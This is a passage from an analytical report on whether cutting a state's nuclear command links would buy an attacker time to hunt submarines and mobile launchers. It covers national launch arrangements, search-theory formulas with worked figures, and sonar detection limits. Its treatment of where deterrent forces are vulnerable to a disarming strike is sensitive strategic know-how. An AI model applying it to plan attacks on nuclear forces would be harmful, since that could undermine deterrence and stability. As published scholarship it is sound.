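The minimum length of the delay matters much less to an attacker that has already decided to strike, perhaps because it believes the other side is about to launch. For that attacker, any delay might help, even one of unknown length. This weak version of the argument is quite plausible. But a government that can still choose peace needs a better reason to attack than the hope of a long outage.

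### When the disruption is the warning

The victim may also react to the disruption itself. If warning screens go blank and links to the forces fail within a few minutes of each other, leaders could reasonably conclude that a nuclear attack has begun. Under Canopy Wing they would have been right, since the blocking was meant to come immediately before the attack. Winter-Levy warns that anything resembling a cyberattack on nuclear command could set off an escalating crisis, even if the intruder only wanted to keep its access for later.

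In the 1980s the KGB ran Project RYaN, a large intelligence effort to detect signs that the West was preparing a surprise attack. *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, presents East German records of the project, whose catalogue of 292 indicators included significant changes in Western communications. Soviet leaders particularly feared a strike that would decapitate their command system, and a failure in their own communications would have been much more direct evidence of such a strike than a change in Western ones.

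RYaN also gives some reason for caution about this. The KGB's Lev Shapkin and the East German spy chief Markus Wolf worried about being deceived by false indicators, and Wolf insisted on checking whether events really amounted to a crisis. Schaefer and colleagues disagree somewhat about how frightened Soviet leaders were. The project generated a great deal of paperwork, and the Soviet Union never launched because of it. But the people running it never had to interpret a sudden failure of Soviet nuclear command during a war.

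Such a failure might even speed up retaliation. If a state would normally ride out an attack and respond after six hours, but half its links fail and its leaders fear losing the rest, they may order retaliation within the first hour. The attacker would then have five hours less to find the state's submarines and mobile launchers. The political scientist Stephen Cimbala, whom Gartzke and Lindsay quote, thinks a government that suddenly discovered holes in its warning and response systems might strike first instead of riding out an attack.

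Gartzke and Lindsay think a government that learned its command system was compromised might instead realise it was weaker than it had thought and seek a settlement. That is more likely if it makes the discovery during a tense negotiation than if the system fails while missiles are in the air. The attacker would have to guess how the government would react, and it could not test that beforehand either.

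## What nuclear forces do when orders stop arriving

Suppose an attack cuts a capital off from its nuclear forces for several hours. The attacker gains time to search only if the crews who still have weapons hold their fire. Whether they would depends on instructions their government gave them long before, and nuclear-armed states have given quite different instructions.

Every nuclear-armed state wants its weapons to fire whenever the right person orders it, and never otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver calls this the "always/never" dilemma. *The Finger on the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019) compares all nine nuclear-armed states and finds that each has struck a slightly different balance. If a crew needs a code from headquarters, it cannot start a war by itself, but it may be unable to fire if headquarters is lost. Letting the crew fire without a code reduces that risk but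 makes an unauthorized launch harder to prevent.

States have roughly four kinds of arrangements for what their nuclear forces do when orders from the capital stop arriving, and a state can use more than one at once.

| What silence means | Examples | Main public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for a valid order | American submarines since about 1997 | Published research on code locks |
| Take orders from somewhere else | American airborne command posts | Official descriptions of the aircraft; the rules on authority are classified |
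| Follow instructions given earlier | British letters of last resort; American commanders from 1957 to 1968 | Official confirmation that the letters exist, and interviews for most of the rest; declassified American documents |
| Fire once set conditions are met | Russia's Perimeter system; North Korea's 2022 law | Accounts by a former insider and a journalist; the text of the law |

### American submarines and their airborne back-up

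An American submarine crew cannot launch its missiles without codes from outside the submarine. Lewis and Tertrais write that the launch message contains these codes, proof that the order is legitimate, and the plan and timing. At least two people on board check the message. The captain and the executive officer then take the launch key from a double safe, to which each knows only one combination. Four people take part in the launch itself. The submarines were the last American nuclear force to get locks that need an outside code, in about 1997.

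If no message comes, the crew waits, so the second premise of the delay argument holds for that submarine. But the United States has worked hard to make sure that a message does come. Its airborne command posts include the E-4B, a converted Boeing 747 that can stand in for the Pentagon's command centre. Another, the E-6B, can stand in for Strategic Command in Nebraska, which normally passes the order on to the forces. The E-6B's trailing antenna lets it contact the submarines directly.

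Very low frequencies reach further into seawater than other radio signals do. The distance over which a signal loses about 63 per cent of its strength is

δ = √(2 / ωμσ),

where ω is 2π times the frequency, μ the magnetic permeability of water and σ its conductivity. For a very-low-frequency signal at 20 kHz, δ is about 1.8 metres. For a satellite phone it is around a centimetre. A submarine can therefore pick up very low frequencies on a wire that it trails just below the surface, but if it goes too deep it hears nothing, even in peacetime. Silence by itself is weak evidence of a war.

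According to Hays, if the ground centres stop working, the general or admiral aboard the E-6B has authority to direct nuclear operations, under classified rules on how command passes down. It is not publicly known whether that officer could order a launch without hearing from the president or any successor. If so, the aircraft are more than a backup communications link, and an attacker would have to silence them as well as the president.

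### When commanders could decide for themselves

Pre-delegation means that a leader authorises subordinates in advance to use nuclear weapons under set conditions. The United States did this earlier in the Cold War. From 1957 to 1968, according to Lewis and Tertrais, senior commanders could order nuclear use if there was no time for a presidential decision or if the president could not reach the military. A commander in this position would have seen the attack, tried and failed to get orders, and then ordered nuclear use personally.

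The main evidence is good because it includes President Eisenhower's own instructions, now declassified. How far down the authority went is less certain. Lewis and Tertrais say it "possibly" reached the next level of command, drawing partly on the memoir of Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear war plans at the time.

Pre-delegated authority does not always allow retaliation. From 1965 until 1992, the commander of North American air defence also had advance authority, but only after repeated attempts to contact civilian leaders. The commander could use only low-yield defensive weapons, and only over American or Canadian territory and waters. These might have destroyed incoming bombers but would not have damaged Soviet cities. An attacker who learned that a rival had pre-delegated authority would still need to know which weapons it covered.

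### Britain's letters of last resort

Britain keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines, and it is close enough to Russia that its leaders might have very little time to send an order. By the early 1970s, according to Naval Gazing's *Letters of Last Resort* (2026), the threat of a surprise Soviet attack on the whole command system had become too great to ignore. In response, the government put a sealed letter from the prime minister aboard each submarine.

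Officials have confirmed little about these letters. The prime minister told Parliament in a written answer, reprinted in Parallel Parliament's *Trident Missiles* (2015), that incoming prime ministers give written instructions to the commanders of Britain's nuclear-armed submarines. The Ministry of Defence acknowledged the letters in *Information regarding how the handwritten sealed letters by the new Prime Minister* (2019) but would not say how a new one reaches a submarine already at sea. *Cabinet Office declines to share information it holds about PM's nuke orders* (Pashby, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the Cabinet Office admitted to holding information about the options open to a prime minister but refused to release it on grounds of national security.

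Historians' interviews, journalism and a few old documents supply the rest. They suggest roughly the following procedure:

1. The submarine stops hearing from naval headquarters. The commander cannot radio home to ask why, because an enemy submarine might detect the transmission.
2. The crew listens for other signs that the British state still exists, such as messages from other parts of the navy and the defence ministry. It also listens for the BBC. The historian Peter Hennessy, whom James Acton quotes in Arms Control Wonk's *MAD nukes and Englishmen* (2007), says that one of the last tests, over several days, is whether Radio 4's *Today* programme has gone silent.
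3. If the commander concludes that an attack has destroyed Britain and nobody is left to give orders, the commander opens the letter.
4. The letter tells the commander to retaliate, not to retaliate, to join a surviving ally such as the United States or Australia, or to use personal judgement.

It is not clear how long all this takes. The War Zone's *Letters Of Last Resort Are Post-Apocalyptic Orders for UK Vanguard Sub Crews* mentions a rumoured wait of a few days. But according to a June 1983 Cabinet Office brief about an older class of submarine, the commander was to take the first step after clear evidence of a nuclear attack, or after only four hours without any naval communications from Britain. That step was to open a letter from the head of the fleet, which set out the conditions for opening the prime minister's letter. The checks have presumably changed. According to Naval Gazing,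 the BBC closed Radio 4's long-wave service in 2026, and it is unclear what crews listen for now.

Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that the letters were a reason why destroying a command system might not prevent retaliation. This is a good reason, because a British crew needs no code from London and may still fire even if no message ever comes from London again. The letters are much less useful against a short delay. If the commander spends three days confirming that Britain has been destroyed, a six-hour outage ends long before anyone opens the safe. And if the attack has destroyed only the command system, the crew may still hear plenty of British radio traffic and keep waiting.

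Retaliation is not certain even when the commander opens the letter. James Callaghan, prime minister in the late 1970s, is the only prime minister to have hinted at his choice, apparently to retaliate. Acton heard senior naval figures suggest that commanders might use their own judgement even if the letter told them to fire. New prime ministers destroy their predecessors' letters unopened, so a spy could not learn much from past ones.

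### Perimeter and the North Korean law

Winter-Levy described Perimeter, a Soviet system also known as the Dead Hand, as designed to retaliate automatically if it determined that an attack had destroyed the country's leadership. Lewis and Tertrais say instead that officers still give the order in Perimeter, and that people often confuse it with a fully automatic system that the Soviet Union considered in the 1980s but never put into service.

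In their account, three conditions must hold before Perimeter can send a launch order:

1. The Kremlin or the General Staff has activated the system.
2. There have been confirmed nuclear explosions on Russian territory.
3. The system's officers have lost all contact with the political and military leadership.

The officers can then launch rockets that carry radio transmitters instead of warheads. As they fly over the country, the rockets broadcast the order to the nuclear forces. The United States had a similar rocket system until 1991.

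General Sergei Karakaev, the commander of Russia's missile forces, confirmed to the newspaper *Komsomolskaya Pravda* in 2011 that Perimeter existed and was on duty. The evidence for the three conditions is weaker, coming mainly from a book by Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet missile officer, and another by the journalist David Hoffman. The conditions may also be out of date. Still, the version with officers in it seems more likely, partly because Yarynich had direct experience of Soviet nuclear command and partly because it fits the strict central control that Soviet leaders kept over their weapons. Lewis and Tertrais infer that Perimeter was the only exception to a general Soviet refusal to pre-delegate.

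Even with people making the final decision, Perimeter is a problem for an attacker because losing contact with the leaders is one of the conditions that would let the officers act. The officers might hesitate, or the attacker might strike before anyone has activated the system. But it would be unwise to count on striking first in a serious crisis, when most submarines and mobile launchers would already be hidden.

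North Korea has gone further, at least in law. Its parliament adopted a law in September 2022 that gives Kim Jong Un sole power over nuclear weapons. But the law also requires a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately", following a plan made in advance, if an attack endangers the command system. No nuclear explosion has to come first, so a cyberattack on the command system might be enough if the people carrying out the plan took the wording literally.

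The text is official, so North Korea clearly wants its enemies to believe that its forces would respond automatically, but the law doesn't show whether it has made the necessary arrangements. "Automatically" could refer to a machine, or to officers with standing orders to act without further permission. It could also be a bluff, since passing a law costs much less than building a reliable warning system. An attacker planning to use a few hours of confusion to search for North Korea's mobile launchers would have to decide which of these to believe.

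### China, France, India and Pakistan

There is much less evidence for these four countries. Saltini (2023), in *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*, finds that China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States all emphasise human oversight of nuclear decisions, but that it is unclear how far they mean the same thing by it. This emphasis rules out little about what forces would do when orders stop arriving, because a submarine captain acting on a letter that a prime minister wrote years earlier is still a human making a decision.

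According to Lewis and Tertrais, French nuclear weapons have locks that need codes, so a submarine crew cut off from Paris probably cannot fire on its own. Under the French constitution, the head of the Senate is first in line to take over from the president, followed by the government. France has not said publicly what a submarine commander should do if none of these people can be reached.

In China, the Central Military Commission, a body of Communist Party and military leaders, controls the nuclear forces. Most Chinese warheads are in storage, so an interruption in orders might keep many of them from reaching a launcher. But China has not said whether the commanders of submarines on patrol need a new order from Beijing to launch. The Jamestown Foundation believes China has probably not automated retaliation, but that doesn't settle whether those commanders could launch on their own.

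In January 2003 India's government announced that it had approved "alternate chains of command" for nuclear retaliation. Presumably someone outside the usual leadership could give the order, but the announcement did not specify who, or how that person would contact a submarine.

Pakistan is also on Lewis and Tertrais's list of states with coded controls. It has no missile submarine, but it has short-range missiles meant to stop an Indian invasion, and these would be of little use if their crews were still waiting for codes as Indian forces advanced. Pakistan therefore has a reason to send out codes early in a war, though whether it would do so is a guess.

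### The same outage under three arrangements

An invented example shows how much these differences matter. A state plans to ride out a nuclear attack and retaliate after six hours. An attacker sets off nuclear weapons on the state's territory and cuts the capital off from the submarines for 12 hours, but the leaders survive and still decide to retaliate at hour six. The table compares three possible arrangements for the submarines.

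| Arrangement | What happens | Time of retaliation | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crews wait for a coded order from the capital | The order gets through when the links recover | Hour 12 | 6 hours |
| An airborne commander can take over | The commander gives the order at hour 7 | Hour 7 | 1 hour |
| Officers can fire after explosions and lost contact | They spend two hours making sure, then fire | Hour 2 | Minus 4 hours |

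The attacker gets six more hours to search under the first arrangement and one more under the second. Under the third, it gets four hours less than if it had left the links alone.

More generally, let T be the time at which the state would have retaliated without disruption, R the time at which the links recover, and B the time at which a back-up commander is ready to act. Let C be the time at which crews or officers may fire without a new order. If the leaders and the back-up commander would both wait until at least T, the state retaliates at

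min( max(T, R), max(T, B), C ).

If one of the arrangements does not exist, its time is infinite. The delay is the result minus T, and it is negative whenever C is less than T.

The British letters also fit this formula. If the checks take three days and the letter orders retaliation, C is 72 hours. In a 12-hour outage, the letter makes no difference because the capital is back in touch before the checks are finished. If the links never recover and there is no back-up commander, the submarine fires at hour 72, whereas without the letter it would not fire at all.

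The third row of the table depends on officers obeying their instructions quickly. They might doubt the evidence or refuse to fire. But the attacker needs them to hesitate for at least four hours to be no worse off than without the disruption, and longer to gain anything.

### Where silence does stop retaliation

Despite Perimeter and the letters, codes and the need for positive orders do stop some forces from firing when they hear nothing, as governments intended. Lewis and Tertrais list the United States, Russia, France and Pakistan as the countries known to have coded controls. Russia's ordinary procedures are especially strict. The president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff prepare the authorisation together, and at least until the early 1990s the General Staff and the commanders below it each had to send a separate code. If nobody has activated Perimeter, a Russian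 crew that hears nothing probably waits, much as an American one does.

For these forces the second premise is sound, so the argument depends more on the first. Naval Gazing says that because American crews need codes, the United States must pay for a very robust communications system, or an attack could make its weapons useless. Britain spends less on communications and trusts its officers more. An attacker may therefore find that forces with strict code locks also have many back-up links, while crews with fewer links can act without them.

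The argument for delay is strongest against a state that has copied other countries' locks on nuclear weapons but not their back-ups for when orders stop arriving. A country just starting to send nuclear weapons to sea could be in this position for a while, especially if its leaders do not fully trust their navy. Several hours without orders might then keep a submarine from firing, but the attacker would still have to find it.

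The attacker would also have to know that the rival was such a state. Standing orders are among governments' most closely guarded secrets. The United States kept Eisenhower's instructions to its commanders secret for decades. A leader can also change standing orders much faster than engineers can replace a radio. In a crisis, a president who normally keeps tight control might quietly authorise a few commanders to act if contact is lost.

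## How much searching a few hours allow

If an attack interrupts orders and the crews hold their fire, the attacker has some hours to look for submarines and launchers. What it can achieve depends mostly on what it knew at the start. It may already be tracking a target and know its current position. It may have lost the target recently and know roughly where to look. Or it may never have found the target.

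An attacker that is already tracking a target doesn't have to search for it. *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) quotes Admiral David Jeremiah, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, on how closely American submarines followed Soviet missile submarines in the Cold War: "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were". Such an attacker needs only enough time to order the strike and deliver its weapons.

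Li (2007), in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, reached a similar conclusion about launchers. Li supposed that the United States knew where about 20 Chinese launchers were when it fired, and that the launchers kept driving for the 14 minutes its missiles took to arrive. Li thought the United States had more than enough warheads to destroy them all anyway, and that the launchers would survive only if it did not know where they were when it fired.

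### The random-search formula

The mathematics of searching a large area dates from the Second World War. According to *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (2026), it began in a US Navy research group that wanted an efficient way to find hostile submarines. The mathematician Bernard Koopman developed much of the theory. Coast guards now use it to look for people lost at sea, and the U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* (1996) derives the main formula in a few steps.

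Suppose a target is equally likely to be anywhere in an area A. A searcher moves at speed V and notices everything within a strip of width W along its path, but nothing outside it. Its sweep rate, the area it examines per hour, is VW. The sweep rates of all the searchers add up to R. After t hours they have examined an area of Rt, with any part examined twice counted twice.

Now divide the search into n short stretches, placed independently of one another. Each stretch has a chance of Rt/(nA) of covering the target, so it misses with probability 1 − Rt/(nA). The search fails only if every stretch misses, which has probability (1 − Rt/(nA))ⁿ. As n grows, this approaches exp(−Rt/A). The chance of finding the target is therefore

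P = 1 − exp(−Rt/A).

When Rt equals A, the searchers have done enough work to cover the whole area once. But they have covered some parts twice and others not at all, so their chance of success is only 63 per cent.

If the target stays still, the searchers can do better by sweeping the area in parallel lanes. With perfect sensors, they are certain to find it in one full sweep. Stefanick explains that this fails against a submarine because the submarine may move into a lane the searchers have already finished. They can then cover the whole area without finding it.

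Stefanick calls the search for missile submarines "an irreducibly random process". The chance of success rises as the search goes on but never reaches 100 per cent. To reach 95 per cent, Rt/A has to equal −ln 0.05, or about 3, so the search takes about three times as long as one full sweep. Reaching 99 per cent takes about 4.6 times as long as a full sweep.

The U.S. Coast Guard treats the random-search formula as the lower limit for an organised search and the perfect sweep as the upper limit. With enough effort to cover the whole area once, a random search has a 63 per cent chance of finding the target and a perfect sweep has a 100 per cent chance. A more realistic sensor, which detects nearby objects more reliably than distant ones, gives about 79 per cent when searchers follow careful parallel lanes. The difference almost disappears when there is time to examine only a small part of the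 area. At 5 per cent of the area, a perfect search has a 5 per cent chance of success and a random one 4.9 per cent. Using AI to plan better search paths would therefore improve a short search very little, unless the AI could also work out where the target was likely to be.

### A million square kilometres of sea

Suppose 20 searchers look for a submarine in an area of one million square kilometres, about the size of Egypt. Each moves at 18.5 km/h (10 knots) and searches a strip 20 km wide, so it covers 370 km² an hour. Together they cover 7,400 km² an hour, so searching the whole area once would take 135 hours, or nearly six days.

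In six hours the searchers have a 4.3 per cent chance of finding the submarine. They would need about 17 days for a 95 per cent chance. With five submarines moving independently, they would need nearly 26 days for a 95 per cent chance of finding them all.

The numbers are invented, so it is worth seeing how much they matter.

| Assumption | Chance of finding one submarine in six hours | Time to reach 95 per cent |
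|---|---|---|
| As above | 4.3 per cent | 17 days |
| Each searcher senses 10 km instead of 20 km | 2.2 per cent | 34 days |
| The area is 10 million km² | 0.4 per cent | 169 days |
| There are 200 searchers | 36 per cent | 40 hours |
| The area is 100,000 km² | 36 per cent | 40 hours |
| There are 200 searchers and the area is 100,000 km² | 99 per cent | 4 hours |

The chance of finding the submarine in a given time depends only on the ratio of R to A. For a 95 per cent chance in six hours, the attacker would need a ratio about 67 times as high as in the first row. It could reach that ratio with 1,350 searchers, or with the original 20 if it knew that the submarine was in a square about 120 km on each side. Doubling the sweep rate would raise the six-hour chance to only 8.5 per cent.

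A small search area is probably the most realistic way for a search of a few hours to succeed. Stefanick notes that American missile submarines have direct access to tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean, while Russia and China keep theirs in smaller seas near home. But those seas are where Russia and China can best defend their submarines.

The formula assumes that searchers never mistake anything else for a submarine, which overstates how well they can search. According to Stefanick, a search in a noisy ocean involves thousands or millions of decisions an hour about whether a signal is a target. If operators make their equipment very sensitive, they get too many false alarms, but if they reduce the sensitivity, they miss real submarines. Spending half their time checking false alarms would halve their sweep rate.

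### What the delay itself adds

If the other side would have retaliated T hours after the attack anyway, a delay of D hours adds only the chance of finding the submarine between T and T + D:

value of the delay = exp(−RT/A) − exp(−R(T + D)/A).

The first and second terms are the chances that the submarine is still hidden at T and at T + D. Suppose the state would have retaliated after six hours and the disruption delays it by another six. With the 20 searchers, the chance that the submarine is still hidden falls from 95.7 to 91.5 per cent, so the delay raises the chance of finding it by about 4 percentage points. If the state had planned to wait 10 days, the same delay would add less than one point, since the searchers would probably have found the submarine already.

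A delay that doubles the time available raises the chance of finding the submarine by at most 25 percentage points, however good the searchers are. If x is the chance that the submarine is still hidden at T, doubling the time lowers that chance to x², so the gain is x − x², which is largest when x is one half. The gain is small when the searchers are poor, because they will probably not find the submarine in the extra time either, and when they are very good, because they will probably have found it before the delay begins.

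Some states may respond slowly enough to give an attacker a great deal of time to search, even if nothing delays them. Li describes a Chinese exercise, reported by the state news agency Xinhua, in which launchers set out after a simulated nuclear attack. Their crews fitted the warheads on the fifth day and simulated a launch on the eighth. A six-hour delay would have lengthened that schedule by about 3 per cent. The exercise took place before China had its present warning system, so China may now plan to respond much faster.

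### When the trail is still warm

An attacker that has recently lost a target can start with a much smaller area, but must search it quickly. *The Diesel Submarine Flaming Datum Problem* (Hohzaki and Washburn, 2001) traces the problem's name to wartime convoys. When a submarine torpedoed a ship, the burning ship marked where the submarine had recently been, and the escorts began their search there. A mobile launcher can likewise give away its position by firing a missile.

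If the target can move at speed U, t hours after the last sighting it could be anywhere within a circle of radius Ut. The circle's area is πU²t², so it quadruples whenever the time doubles. The searchers' sweep rate does not grow, so their chance of finding the target in any given hour keeps falling.

Washburn (1980), in *Expanding Area Search Experiments*, gives a formula for this case by the analyst Paul Coggins. If the search begins τ hours after the last sighting, the chance of finding the target by time t is

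P = 1 − exp[−(R/πU²)(1/τ − 1/t)].

As t increases, 1/t shrinks towards zero, and P levels off at 1 − exp[−R/(πU²τ)]. Even an endless search may therefore fail.

The table applies the formula to a submarine that can move at 10 km/h, with one searcher from the earlier example looking for it.

| Search begins | Chance after six hours of searching | Chance after an endless search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour after the last sighting | 64 per cent | 69 per cent |
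| 2 hours after | 36 per cent | 44 per cent |
| 6 hours after | 9 per cent | 18 per cent |
| 12 hours after | 3 per cent | 9 per cent |

Arriving early matters far more than searching for longer. If the searcher arrives after one hour, delaying retaliation from hour six to hour 12 raises the chance of success only from 62 to 66 per cent. *Solution of the Retiring Search Problem* (Morse, 1977) reaches much the same conclusion about a more careful search that spirals out from the last known position. Once such a search has lasted as long as the searchers took to arrive, they have at least 80 per cent of the chance of success that unlimited time would give them.

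Washburn tested Coggins's formula on student officers at the US Naval Postgraduate School. One student steered a pursuer across a screen while another steered an evader that the pursuer could not see. The evader had a 10-second head start, and each game lasted up to a minute. The results fitted the formula reasonably well in three of the four settings, and in the fourth the pursuers did worse than it predicted. One pursuer searched in spirals without success before realising that the evader had gone back to the centre and stayed there. A one-minute game is far simpler than a real search, but the experiment suggests that the formula does not underestimate searchers' chances against a target that is trying to escape.

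### A launcher on the road

A mobile launcher can move faster than a submarine. At 60 km/h, it could be up to 7 km from its last known position after seven minutes, so the area it could be in is at most about 150 km². After an hour, that area is at most about 11,300 km².

These are upper limits, because a launcher has to follow roads and go around mountains and lakes. Li used official statistics from the mid-2000s to estimate that China had 0.17 km of standard road per square kilometre. At that density, the seven-minute circle would contain about 26 km of road and the one-hour circle about 1,900 km. Li also gives a speed limit of 20 km/h for such vehicles on the poorest standard roads in uneven country. At that speed, the one-hour circle would cover about 1,260 km² and contain a little over 200 km of road.

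Satellites and aircraft can examine a few thousand square kilometres much faster than a ship can, so sweep rate may be less of an obstacle on land. But the random-search formula assumes that each look has an independent chance of success. That assumption fails if a launcher is parked under a bridge, because a satellite will miss it on the tenth pass for the same reason as on the first. Extra hours help the attacker find it only if it moves or a different kind of sensor can detect it.

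A launcher that stops also limits the area it could be in, but the attacker does not know when it stopped. The Stanton Foundation's *2021 Nuclear Security Grant Proposal Example*, a research proposal, argues that crews can predict when satellites will be overhead, drive during the gaps in coverage and hide when satellites pass. In a gap of tens of minutes, a launcher could move tens of kilometres unseen. Since some launchers are likely to be hidden whenever the attacker decides to strike, the proposal says the attacker would have to track the whole force for days or even weeks beforehand. A delay of a few hours after the attack begins could not replace that tracking.

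### What the other side does in the same hours

If the attacker disrupts the command system and then searches before it strikes, weapons at known locations have time to leave. Launchers can drive out of their garrisons, and submarines that are ready for sea can leave port. According to *Is the Hunt Back On?*, an article from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, China keeps one of its six missile submarines on patrol at all times. If two more got away during the disruption, the attacker would have three hidden submarines to find.

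The attacker could prevent dispersal by striking the bases immediately, but the explosions would warn the forces already in hiding. Forces still at the bases can disperse only if the order gets through or local commanders can act without it.

Searchers also have to avoid being found. Stefanick considers an American attack submarine looking for a missile submarine in a defended sea, while the defenders use seabed sensors and underwater drones to look for the attack submarine. The longer the attack submarine searches, the more likely it is to pass a sensor or drone.

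Koopman worked out the mathematics of this kind of race. Suppose events A and B happen at random, at steady rates of a and b per hour. The chance that A happens first is

a / (a + b).

If an attack submarine finds its target at a rate of 0.004 per hour and the defenders find the attack submarine at 0.012 per hour, it has a one in four chance of finding its target before being found. If the defenders double their detection rate by doubling their sensors, that chance falls to one in seven. The attack submarine may be in danger even after it finds the missile submarine, because the missile submarine can pass through an area full of the defenders' sensors, and the attack submarine would have to follow.

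The same formula gives the chance that searchers find a given submarine before repair crews restore the links. Suppose the links recover at random after six hours on average, a rate of one sixth per hour. The 20 searchers in the million-square-kilometre case find a given submarine at a rate of 0.0074 per hour. Their chance of finding it in time is 0.0074 / (0.0074 + 0.1667), or about 4 per cent. Real repairs would not happen at a steady rate, since engineers might need an hour to find the fault and then restore several links at once. But the searchers will probably be too late unless the repairs take days.

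### Minutes or weeks

A delay of a few hours is very useful only if the attacker has some idea where the hidden forces are but is not already tracking them. It needs very little delay to destroy forces it is tracking, and it may need days or weeks if it does not know where they are.

Partial tracking does not necessarily put an attacker in that position, because whether a disarming strike is possible depends on the submarines that are hardest to find. If the attacker is following three of five submarines and has completely lost the other two, then in the million-square-kilometre case it has a 4.3 per cent chance of finding each of them in six hours, and about a 0.2 per cent chance of finding both.

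The argument for delay is much stronger if the attacker keeps finding and losing every target. Suppose it makes contact with each target at random intervals and can destroy it on any contact. The random-search formula still applies, with the average time between contacts equal to A/R. The table shows the chance of finding all five targets if a disruption delays the other side's retaliation from hour six to hour 12.

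| Average time between contacts with each target | All five found by hour 6 | All five found by hour 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 135 hours, as in the million-square-kilometre case | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 13.5 hours | 0.6 per cent | 7 per cent |
| 4.5 hours | 22 per cent | 70 per cent |
| 81 minutes | 94 per cent | 99.9 per cent |

With contacts every 4.5 hours, the delay more than triples the chance of finding all five targets. This is an exception to the dilemma, but a fairly narrow one, because the delay adds only 6 or 7 percentage points to that chance if contacts are a third as frequent or a little over three times as frequent. Even in the best case, there is a 30 per cent chance that at least one target survives, and the attacker has to be sure of getting the full six hours.

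The exception is wider for a state that would otherwise fire its hidden forces almost immediately. If the state would have retaliated after half an hour, an attacker with contacts every 81 minutes would have almost no chance of finding all five in time. A six-hour delay would raise that chance to 96 per cent. Even an attacker with very good sensors would still need the delay in this case, because without it there would be hardly any time to use them.

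An attacker with such frequent contacts might prefer to wait in peacetime until it happened to know where all the targets were, and then strike without relying on a delay. But in wartime it could use methods it would usually avoid in peacetime, such as loud active sonar or flights over the other side's territory, so it might make contact more often during the delay than it had before.

The greatest danger to the hider is a sudden improvement in sensors that it has not had time to adapt to. The attacker would have to improve its search thirtyfold to go from a contact every 135 hours to one every 4.5 hours. *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020), from the Foreign Policy Research Institute in the United States, argues that major powers are getting better at destroying moving targets. MacDonald's doctoral thesis, *Hide and Seek* (2021), is more sceptical. It argues that tracking launchers by radar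 from space would take at least 50 satellites and cost a few hundred billion dollars, and that cheap countermeasures could defeat it. In a later talk, *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* (2023), MacDonald argued that simple changes in how crews operate their launchers would be enough to protect the launchers today.

Other countries would see a satellite network of that size going up and have years to respond. Better software could arrive much faster, and in secret, because it could work with sensors already in place. An AI system might recognise targets in data that analysts had dismissed as noise. But Stefanick points out that tracking software cannot fully make up for what noise and a target's movements conceal, however much computing power it has.

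States with few hidden weapons are the most exposed. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Wu (2020) modelled Chinese retaliation against the Soviet Union in 1984 and the United States in 2000 and 2010, and in every case found it far from assured. If a state has only one submarine at sea and the attacker makes contact with it every 13.5 hours on average, delaying retaliation from hour six to hour 12 raises the chance of finding the submarine from 36 to 59 per cent. Larger numbers of hidden weapons make the attacker's task much harder. If all of China's 130 or so intercontinental launchers were in the field, an attacker with a 99 per cent chance of finding each one would have only a 27 per cent chance of finding them all.

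## Finding and following missile submarines

The search examples so far assumed that each searcher could detect a submarine up to 10 km away, and so cover a strip of sea 20 km wide. The real distance can be 1 km or 60 km, depending on the submarine, the water and the sensor. An attacker may also be able to skip the search if it is already following the submarines. During the Cold War, American attack submarines, which hunt ships and other submarines, detected Soviet missile submarines soon after they left port and followed them for weeks.

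### Why navies listen

Most radar signals fade within about a centimetre of seawater, so radar can map the surface of the sea but not what lies beneath it. Light travels further. In the clearest ocean, about 1 per cent of sunlight reaches 200 metres, but light fades much sooner in murky coastal water.

Sound travels well under water, so navies search mainly with sonar. Passive sonar is a set of underwater microphones, often in a long line called an array, that picks up noise from a submarine's machinery and propeller. It gives the direction of the noise but not, by itself, the distance. Active sonar sends out a pulse of sound and calculates the distance from the time the echo takes to return.

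A rough rule shows how much quietness matters. If sound spreads evenly in all directions, its intensity falls with the square of the distance. A listener can then detect a submarine that makes noise of strength S, against background noise of strength N, out to a distance of

r = k√(S/N),

where k depends on the equipment. Making the submarine 100 times quieter cuts the distance tenfold, and so does making the sea 100 times noisier. Stefanick reports that noise in the deep centre of the South China Sea can vary by a factor of 100 between winter and summer. In the Barents Sea, north of Russia, growing ship traffic has recently raised it about tenfold per decade, which would by itself cut the distance by two thirds.

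Real distances are less tidy, because sound bends as the water temperature changes and loses strength when it hits the seabed. Chinese naval researchers estimated how far away American equipment could hear Chinese submarines in the Miyako Strait, a 250 km gap between Japanese islands that leads to the open Pacific. Stefanick gives their results:

| Listening equipment | Slow submarine | Fast submarine |
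|---|---|---|
| Array towed behind a ship | 1–6 km | 3–49 km |
| Large array on the seabed | 5–63 km | 50–90 km |

A missile submarine on patrol can usually move slowly, so the left-hand column matters more. The distances would be shorter in shallower water. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) finds that warming seas are also shortening these distances in most of the areas it examined.

Active sonar can detect a silent submarine, but it reveals the searcher's position. The sound weakens both on the way out and on the way back, so under the same simple assumptions the echo's intensity falls with the fourth power of the distance. Doubling the distance at which the searcher can detect a submarine therefore takes 16 times the power, which quadruples the distance at which the submarine can hear the pulse and turn away. This makes active sonar better suited to a navy that is defending its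 own waters and doesn't need to hide. Such a navy can also place silent receivers far from the source of the pulse, so that an intruder doesn't know where they are.

### False alarms

False alarms are a problem for every kind of sensor. Suppose a network's software checks a million faint signals an hour and wrongly reports a submarine once in every 100,000. That produces 240 false alarms a day. If only five submarines are in the area, nearly every report will be false.

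The errors also build up when software follows a submarine over time. The software joins separate reports into a track, and a handful of false reports can form a track that looks just like a real one. Stefanick explains that above a certain density of false alarms, which varies by system, the software loses the real target even with unlimited computing power.

Better data helps more. A longer array or a longer listening time can separate a submarine from background noise more clearly, though the ocean distorts sound enough to limit both. A network can also pick up weaker signals by pooling raw recordings from many sensors before checking them for a submarine. This requires moving large amounts of data, which is difficult for underwater drones because they cannot use radio.

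AI can help a sonar system extract more information from its data, but only up to the limit of what the data contains. Outsiders can't easily judge how much AI would add, because there is no public information on how close today's systems already are to that limit.

### Magnetism, wakes and satellites

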